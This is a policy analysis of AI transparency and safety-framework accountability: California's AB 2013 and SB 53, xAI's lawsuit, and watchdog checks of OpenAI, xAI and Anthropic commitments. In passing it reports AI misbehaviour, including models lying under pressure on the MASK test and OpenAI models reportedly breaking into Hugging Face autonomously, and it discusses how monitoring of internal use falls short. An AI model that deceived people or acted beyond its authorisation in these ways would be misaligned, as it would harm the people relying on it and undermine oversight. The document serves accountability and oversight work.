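| Level | What the reader gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Facts about the data, where it came from and how the company processed it | Does this product use personal data at all? |
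| Lookup | A yes or no for a given work or person | Did the company train on my book? |
| Sample | Part of the data | Does the data represent people like me? (if the sample is large and random) |
| Full access | All the data | Any of the above |

AB 2013 requires companies only to describe their training data. A novelist who reads that a company trained on "books" still doesn't know whether it used their novel. A lookup for individual works would settle the question, but none of the laws that the researchers examined requires one. A sample would rarely help. If the company released a random 1% of its documents, a novel it had used would have only a 1 in 100 chance of appearing, so the novel's absence would mean very little. With full access, the novelist could search for the book, probably with technical help.

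Questioning a chatbot is no substitute for a training data statement. A model can train on a book and never reproduce it. It can also complete passages that weren't in its training data word for word, by joining fragments of other text.

The argument about descriptions has two exceptions. If a company stated that all its data was in the public domain, living novelists could conclude that their books were not used, though they would have to take the company's word for it. If a company named a collection with a public catalogue, novelists could look there. Companies could have named such collections under AB 2013's topic of "sources or owners", so part of the problem is how they have answered, not the level of disclosure itself. For other purposes, a description is enough. A union that wants to know who labelled the data needs only a paragraph, but AB 2013 does not require companies to provide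 it.

In June 2026, California's legislators were again debating AB 412, a bill that would go further by making developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist. That is a serious problem for a full list, since copyright arises as soon as someone creates a work and no register covers everything. It is less serious for a lookup, where the author supplies the text and the company only has to search for it. But Shen and colleagues warn that lookups would be costly, could reveal how a company trains its models, and would need a rule for near matches such as paraphrases and translations.

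OpenAI's copyright counsel, Mark Gray, urged California legislators not to require the company to tell copyright holders whether it used their works, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). He pointed to the industry's growing cooperation with rights holders.

### The companies' case for general statements

The drafting history favors the companies because legislators chose a weaker phrase in response to the objection about trade secrets. Goodwin notes that the law does not define how much detail a "high-level summary" needs, and that no official had issued guidance by January. Developers regard their choice of data and their cleaning methods as something like a secret recipe. They often cannot verify the licensing status of data they got from others, so "may be protected by copyright" could be an honest account of what they know about a given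 file.

A vague answer about copyright is a poor description of a whole dataset, however, because a company that copies much of the public web knows that some of it is under copyright. Shen and colleagues suggest that companies may also be vague because a full answer could help someone sue them under copyright or privacy law. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so a vague answer may be safer for the company than a full one.

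### xAI's challenge to the law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It has nevertheless published a statement of its own, in similarly broad terms.

One of xAI's arguments relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that such a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. This helps xAI with models older than the law. But xAI must also show that the law would force it to reveal something valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted statements without apparent difficulty.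 If those statements are enough, xAI has to explain why its own would be more damaging. On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. American courts are fairly lenient when a state makes businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants a much stricter test, under which California would have to prove a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. It adds that the law is too vague to follow.

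California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that the statements help consumers choose between products and are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state's lawyers also say that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

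On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the statements as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a moderately strict constitutional test. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's case guide, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on trade secrets, speech or vagueness. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where its power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. Companies must still publish the statements. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law during the case, so the main constitutional questions will stay open whichever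 way the court rules.

California's defence of the law could hurt watchdogs. The less the law requires, the easier it is to defend against the trade secret claim. But if the courts uphold it because it requires so little, a future attorney general will find it harder to demand the names of datasets. Sokhansanj thinks a win for xAI on free speech could also put SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in doubt. The trade secret claim is less of a threat to SB 53, which lets companies redact their trade secrets.

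### What watchdogs have done with the statements

Johnston's spring 2026 article is the one documented case of a watchdog checking a statement against other records. The most useful check was also the simplest, and any reader could repeat it in an afternoon. Anthropic wrote that the collection period for public data "can be found in the relevant model's model or system card", but Johnston found no such period in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, then the newest public model. Neither the statement nor the system card gave the dates when Anthropic first used its datasets, which the law also requires.

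Some of Johnston's other points are harder to prove. Court records show that Anthropic hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning and that it downloaded pirated libraries, yet its statement mentions neither. The law covers training data, so a watchdog would need records showing that Anthropic trained a covered model on the books, not just that it acquired them. Johnston also acknowledges that the scanning might fall under the statement's mention of "commercial arrangements" with third parties.

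The claim in the article's title is the least useful to other watchdogs. A detection program classed the whole statement as AI-generated, and Johnston took the program's advertised error rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean a 99.99% chance that this was correct. That does not follow, because the chance also depends on how common AI-written statements are. AI authorship also wouldn't show that the contents were false. Readers can at least see the word "DRAFT" in the published file's title for themselves.

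Johnston reports receiving no reply from Anthropic, but thinks its statement may be the best among its peers. There is no public record of an author, union or consumer group using any company's statement to obtain a correction or a licence. Goodwin expected other developers to model their statements on OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so company lawyers may have read the statements more closely than anyone else so far.

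Several watchdogs have instead defended the law in court. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups that compares the statements to an ingredient label. According to S.T.O.P. (2026), an anti-surveillance group, one of the brief's arguments is that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. That argument depends only on xAI having published a statement, whatever it contains. The brief also mentions parents who want to know whether a chatbot was trained on datasets known to contain images of child sexual abuse. None of the twelve topics specifically covers such material, so a parent could read a fully compliant statement and still not find out.

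## Checking a model release against the company's safety framework

A safety framework includes promises about what a company will do, while a training data statement describes what it has already done. With each new release, outsiders can see whether the company kept those promises. SB 53 now requires large developers to keep them.

### The method step by step

The watchdog compares two documents from the same company, the framework and the system card for the new model.

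1. Find a promise in the framework, and save a dated copy of the version in force on the day of the release.
2. Split the promise into its trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and the action the company must then take. Look up any defined terms, and read the table headings and footnotes for further conditions.
3. Find the company's own statement that the model met the condition. It may be in the system card or in a public remark by an executive.
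4. Look for the required action in the release documents. The company may describe it in different words, so read the whole section on safeguards.
5. Quote both passages to the company and ask where it took the action.
6. Publish the passages side by side, with their dates and the company's reply.

A group without engineers can check a release against the company's safety framework because it can use the company's own findings. Testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes specialists, but if the company has already announced that it can, nobody outside needs to repeat the tests. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing such findings with each major new model, so readers know where to look.

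The fourth step is weaker, because a company may have taken an action without writing about it. System cards are often summaries of longer internal reports, so asking the company can reveal more. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk tests for an upgraded model. A spokesperson first replied that the older tests still applied, then mentioned additional ones when asked again, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of several such checks.

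### What OpenAI promised and what it wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore California's SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law.

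OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists the safeguards OpenAI requires at each level. For High cybersecurity models, these include safeguards against misalignment, the tendency of a model to act against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

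The allegation rests on that table and three passages in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Passage | Date | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, safeguards for High cybersecurity | 15 April 2025 | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when OpenAI uses a model in "large-scale internal deployment" |
| System card, introduction | 5 February 2026 | "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain" |
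| System card, section on internal deployment | 5 February 2026 | Current monitoring does not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" |
| System card, note at the end of that section | 5 February 2026 | Safeguards are needed when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

A watchdog can compare the promise in OpenAI's framework with the admission in the card's introduction. OpenAI wrote there that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High for cybersecurity, but was treating it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The card's caution doesn't help OpenAI much, because in the same paragraph of the card OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".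 Watchdogs can check that claim separately, and SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

In the third passage, OpenAI comes close to admitting that the required action was missing. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed a model's actions afterwards instead of stopping them as they happened. OpenAI thought the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment, but acknowledged that this kind of monitoring fell short of what a formal report on internal safeguards would need.

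The misalignment safeguards apply when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale inside the company, not when it sells the model to customers. A watchdog therefore has to show that OpenAI was using GPT-5.3-Codex in this way. The card offers good indirect evidence, since OpenAI described a "large-scale monitoring system running over all internal Codex usage", and the company did not contest the point in its reply to Nolan.

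### The dispute over one condition

In the last passage in the table, OpenAI defends itself by saying it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, meaning they can carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", or tests of related skills, and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed. The company said it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

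This reading has more support in the 2025 text than OpenAI's critics acknowledge. The words "in conjunction with" appear one column to the left of the safeguards, where OpenAI describes the risks. Only one risk listed there involves a model getting around OpenAI's controls, and it arises in conjunction with long-range autonomy. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which could mean that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, so a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the safeguard for this one.

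But the safeguards column contains no such condition about autonomy, although OpenAI attached conditions to other items in the same cell. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse "for external deployment" and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment".

A second table in the framework also seems to support the Midas Project's case. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI wrote that a High rating in any tracked category would require a "misalignment" safeguards report. Read literally, that covers GPT-5.3-Codex whether or not it is autonomous. However, the column is headed "Potential response", so the report may not be mandatory. The literal reading would also mean that OpenAI had owed a report for every model it had treated as High for biology, starting with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Either the problem is much older than the February allegation or the row covers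 only autonomous models.

Most of the outside readers sided with the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents seemed unambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All of these opinions came after the accusation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is better evidence because nobody was yet arguing about GPT-5.3-Codex. It said that a High cybersecurity rating triggers misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably" as a qualification.

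The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, but a watchdog could only say that it is probably right. A watchdog could defend saying that the company "appears to have broken its framework", but not that it "broke the law".

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, and this argument holds under either reading. In the system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, published in November 2025, OpenAI predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future". It then had about three months to amend one sentence, but instead published its interpretation with the first model that depended on it.

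Suppose OpenAI's reading is right. Someone still has to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it lacked robust tests for this. Other parts of the card point both ways:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.
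- Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.
- In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints despite instructions not to.

A lay reader can find these passages but cannot weigh them. At this point the check stops being a reading exercise.

A lay reader can still notice that OpenAI used two standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of such autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the more cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

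### What happened after February

The argument resumed in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. They had reportedly operated on their own for days. OpenAI already treated the generation that included one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity, so the condition it had relied on in February now seemed to be met. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026).

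Johnston and others also thought the models might have reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This claim was much harder to establish because OpenAI had not said that the models were Critical, and without a company's own admission, a watchdog needs security experts. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged that it was unclear whether the flaws in the Hugging Face attack were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report after its review.

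California's attorney general has since begun investigating OpenAI, though apparently not over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August it announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, alongside broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with state law, and in late September it subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

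In mid-November, California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI made deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Like the Midas Project's February complaint, the suit concerns safeguards on models inside the company. But the Attorney General's Office presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, and it is not known whether the complaint played any part. The office has announced no finding on GPT-5.3-Codex.

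### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, dated 20 August 2025, required a model to have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" before deployment.

MASK is a public test of whether a model will lie under pressure. The tester asks a question neutrally to find out what the model believes, and separately puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model explicitly contradicts a consistent belief. xAI's limit allows up to 499 lies on a test of 1,000 questions.

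Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new coding model. The results table gives a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9 without a percent sign, but the text around the card's other results shows that such figures are percentages. The model therefore lied on about 719 of every 1,000 questions.

AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, noticed the discrepancy. The Information reported it the week Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was violating its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The law was not yet in force, so xAI's broken promise did not violate it.

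xAI had already given its defence in the model card. It intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so it concluded that the MASK results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the high rate, because that training teaches the model to answer every query that shows no clear intent to do something prohibited.

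Anyone with both documents can see the problems with this defence. The framework has no exception for coding models, and earlier in the same card xAI justified running the usual tests by saying that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model". Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger worry with coding agents, which act on computers as well as answering questions. xAI may have had a reasonable case for a different limit for coding models, but it needed to publish that limit before the release.

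Nobody disputes the number, but people disagree about whether it matters. In its post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If that is right, the watchdog caught xAI breaking a promise that would have done little for safety even if xAI had kept it.

### Later scores, including Grok 4.1

Checking xAI's later models against the same limit is harder than it looks, because the figures come from different places and the test changed.

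| Model | Dishonesty rate | Where the figure comes from | Under 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | xAI's card for Grok 4.20 | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | xAI's card for the model | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Microsoft's model catalogue | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Gallagher | Yes, barely |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27% | xAI's card, on a modified MASK | Yes |
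| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | None | xAI's card | Unknown |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.9% | xAI's card, on "MASK-Rectified" | Not comparable |

Gallagher gives Grok 4.1 an "honesty rate of 49%", which would mean that the model was dishonest up to 51% of the time and over the threshold. But Gallagher also describes the figure as just below the threshold, which makes sense only if 49% is the dishonesty rate. A watchdog should confirm the figure and its label in xAI's own card for the model before publishing it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) does not repeat the figure. Its MASK comparison is with Grok 4, although another table includes Grok 4.1.

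The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue entry for customers. "Reasoning" means that the model works through a problem before answering. If the 63% figure is right, xAI exceeded its limit a second time, in one of the model's two modes. In its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI judged the model's overall risk to be low for both malicious use and loss of control.

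The limit had become legally significant by the time xAI released Grok 4.20 in April 2026, because xAI had repeated it in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), written to comply with SB 53. The single-agent version was well within the limit, although xAI did not explain in the card how it had modified the test. xAI gave no score for the version in which several agents work together, because the test interfered with the agents' instructions. A missing score does not prove a breach, but a watchdog could fairly ask xAI how it knew that this version was within the limit.

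In its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI explained that it no longer counted answers as lies when the model was obviously playing a role. The very low rate of lies for Grok 4.6 therefore does not show that xAI's models suddenly became honest.

xAI's framework also contained another number, which has been no use to watchdogs at all. The company promised that its models would answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, as measured by an internal test. In the card for Grok Code Fast 1 it gave no result for that test. In the card for Grok 4.20 it wrote that its filter "refuses almost all direct requests" on these subjects. "Almost all" might mean 99% or 94%, and only the higher figure would satisfy the limit. A number in a promise helps an outsider only if the company later reports the same measurement.

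### What a number changes

Checking Grok Code Fast 1 requires one sentence from the framework and one row from the model card. A journalist can verify the finding in minutes, and a reader who has never heard of MASK can see that 71.9 is above the limit of 50. Checking GPT-5.3-Codex requires two tables, several defined terms and a note deep in a long system card, and there is still no agreed answer ten months later.

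xAI and OpenAI also defended themselves on different grounds. xAI argued that its limit should not matter for a coding model, which leaves the finding intact. OpenAI argued that its promise did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and if that is right, there was no breach.

However, the clearer finding, against xAI, got the weaker response. xAI had not replied a week after AI Lab Watch first posted its criticism. OpenAI gave a journalist a detailed answer and promised to make the wording clearer in future versions. The difference may be due more to the law than to the companies, because SB 53 was in force by February 2026 and OpenAI faced possible fines.

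### Does this kind of checking reward vague promises?

Watchdogs can show that a company missed a number it published, but not that it broke a general promise to act responsibly. Looking for broken promises may therefore discourage companies from making specific ones.

The June 2026 version of xAI's framework no longer contains the MASK limit or any other numerical limit. xAI now promises to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", a judgement it makes itself. Grok Code Fast 1 would have complied with that wording. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 and left its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. Even a long and detailed document may contain few firm promises. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) analysed what the wording of OpenAI's framework commits the company to do and reached the conclusion in their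 title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*.

The timing does not fit the objection well, though. The Information's story appeared around the start of October 2025, but xAI kept the MASK limit when it rewrote its framework at the end of December, even though SB 53 was about to make the framework's promises binding. If public embarrassment were why xAI later dropped the number, it would most likely have done so then. The June version borrows much of its language from the EU's code of practice, so xAI may have been adapting its framework to European rules. That version also dropped the 1-in-20 limit on biology and chemistry questions, which no watchdog is known to have caught xAI breaking.

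Unclear wording also did not keep OpenAI out of trouble. The company had to defend that wording in February and faced the same question again in July, when the facts were worse for it. The ambiguity did protect OpenAI from a definite finding, which matters a great deal to a company that may face a lawsuit.

The objection is strongest against watchdogs that publish only breaches. They could remove much of the incentive by also reporting which promises companies keep and which ones outsiders can't check. xAI would then get credit for Grok 4.20's 27%, with a note that the test was modified. It would also get a worse mark for a framework without limits than for one with a limit it once exceeded.

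When a framework is vague, a watchdog can also ask the company for the missing details. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover thresholds. In its June document, xAI refers to "risk tiers" and to deciding "whether a threshold has been reached", but it does not say what the tiers or thresholds are. A lawyer would have to judge whether that satisfies the statute, but anyone can write to xAI and ask for the tiers and thresholds.

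## Following changes to safety frameworks over time

Someone who read only the June 2026 version of xAI's framework would not know that the company had ever set a limit on dishonest answers. A watchdog needs both versions to notice a deletion like this.

### Keeping dated copies

Tracking these changes is mostly clerical work. The watchdog saves each document with the date in the file name and submits the page to a public archive such as the Wayback Machine, so the company can't easily dispute the copy. It checks for new versions on a schedule and compares each one with the previous version using a word processor's compare function. It logs any real change with the date, the old words, the new words and any reason the company gave.

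Software can monitor these pages for changes, but a person still has to check the alerts. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that sends alerts about policy changes, reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework between 21 July and 11 August 2026, but only a featured article listed on the page had changed. The service counted eight sentences on the page, so it was apparently monitoring the announcement and not the 20-page PDF that contains the rules. A watchdog that relied on the service would have raised a false alarm and might have missed a real change to the PDF.

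Comparing versions is also harder when a company reorganises the document. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for companies to adapt and set two versions side by side in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). METR had moved and renumbered whole sections between August and November, and a simple comparison would mark some of the moved text as deleted. Before announcing that a company has removed a promise, a watchdog should search the rest of the new version for it.

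A log becomes more useful as it grows because it can support conclusions that no single update could. In *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, Naidu (2026) used a year of policies saved by Open Terms Archive, which records companies' terms, to argue that large technology companies were collecting more data for AI training.

### The Seoul Commitment Tracker and Watchtower

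Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at the summit and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The signatories were to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. The UK government announced that they had also agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The text of the commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments*, allows companies to change their approach but requires them to explain why in public updates.

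The Midas Project (2025) used these promises as the criteria for its Seoul Commitment Tracker and published the results on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found every company's risk thresholds vague, though it credited several with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models.

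The Midas Project's grades evidently measure quality as well as completion, since six companies seem to have fulfilled every part and none of them got more than a B-. Anyone can confirm that a framework is missing. But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from both Meta and xAI, though xAI's is a draft, so the Midas Project was judging their contents. A watchdog that cites the tracker should say whether a company failed because its framework was missing or because the Midas Project judged it inadequate.

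The Midas Project's Watchtower is a continuing log of changes to companies' safety policies and of apparent violations, whereas the tracker was a snapshot. In May 2025 the group noticed that xAI had missed its own 10 May deadline for a final framework (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). Gallagher sorts the more recent findings by whether companies evaded, ignored or changed the rules, with the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Grok Code Fast 1 as examples of the first two.

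Watchtower's entry on Google's Gemini 3 "Deep Think" mode shows the value of exact dates. Google updated the mode on 12 February 2026, and it then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but it first said the older tests still applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, and the Midas Project concluded that users had probably had the new model for seven days. The dates and scores are solid, but the Midas Project inferred from them which model was running.

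### Two frameworks from one company

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what the law would formalise. But thirteen days before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic explained that the older policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI similarly added a separate Frontier Governance Framework to its existing Preparedness Framework on 28 May 2026. xAI instead presented its one framework as its means of complying.

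If a promise appears only in the voluntary document, a watchdog has a weaker argument under SB 53 when the company breaks it.

OpenAI's two documents are easy to set side by side. This is how OpenAI wrote its commitment on cyberattacks in the voluntary framework, and how it did so in the *Frontier Governance Framework*:

| Part of the commitment | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (statutory, May 2026) |
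|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High: the model removes bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks | Tier 2: almost the same, but framed as help to "small organizations" |
| Before release to customers | Safeguards against misuse that meet the High standard | "appropriate safety mitigations" |
| Before large-scale use inside OpenAI | Safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard | No safeguard named for this tier |
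| When OpenAI will hold back a release | Until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, until further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| At the highest level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No response named for Tier 3 |

The triggers nearly match, and both documents restrict releases. They differ mainly in the rows on internal use and the highest level, where the voluntary text specifies an action and the statutory text leaves the action to OpenAI's general judgement of acceptable risk. A watchdog that repeated the February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex today would find no equivalent of the disputed sentence in the statutory framework. A lawyer might still argue that the voluntary framework counts, because OpenAI wrote that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices".

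Gallagher similarly criticizes Anthropic's pair of documents because the statutory framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied. Anthropic also published the framework in a form that is hard to copy from, which slows down anyone checking it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies hedge significant actions with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Under its statutory framework, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, so it would comply even if it never did. Firmer wording is possible, as in METR's sample framework, which for one level of cyber ability requires security against most thieves before development and identity checks on certain users before release. METR warns that these measures may not be sufficient.

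The statutory documents may be thinner, but they cover more subjects than the voluntary ones. In April 2025, OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service and monitoring (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has put manipulation back in its statutory framework, but calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no levels for it. According to Anthropic's July 2026 summary, its statutory framework also covers cyberattacks and manipulation, which are not among the thresholds in its voluntary policy. The December announcement had not mentioned manipulation. Without dated copies of the framework, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic widened the document or only its description of it.

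Both companies explain the split by saying that their voluntary policies go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and the newer document an application of it to specific legal duties. Anthropic adds that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense rather than any statutory one. The argument has some merit, because companies would have a reason to make fewer ambitious commitments if each one could lead to a fine. But it depends on the voluntary policies staying ambitious, and Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its policy two months after making the argument.

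### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. If the models outgrew Anthropic's ability to provide those safeguards, the policy "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise held regardless of what other companies did.

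Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, has no such promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will try to meet them if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

Anthropic (2026) published three reasons with the new version:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
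- The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments had not stepped in as Anthropic had hoped.
- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the policy's purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore dropped the commitment before the problem occurred. Readers may see this as prudent planning or as abandoning the commitment too early, depending on how much they trust the company.

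Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason for changing it. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, a promise that gives a company a motive to understate its models' capabilities could make its test results, which outsiders depend on, less reliable.

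In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress, though the goals are not "hard commitments". It also promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises the company would not follow, but raised the concern that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "almost no meaningful commitments" on releasing models remained, because Anthropic only has to make a good argument for safety and also decides whether the argument is good enough.

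Anthropic wrote in December that SB 53 would keep companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". When it later abandoned this commitment, it published its reasons the same day. But it had left the commitment in its voluntary policy, where SB 53's requirement that companies follow their frameworks was least likely to apply.

### How campaigners used the change

Campaigners could cite the change and its date without any technical explanation. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, soon wrote in its newsletter, in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, that leading companies were weakening their commitments as profit incentives grew. It described the lost promise as one never to release catastrophically harmful AI. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes TIME describing it as a pledge never to train a system without guaranteeing adequate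 safety measures beforehand. Both descriptions are broader than the 2023 sentence about a temporary pause. A watchdog that quotes the original wording gives the company less to dispute.

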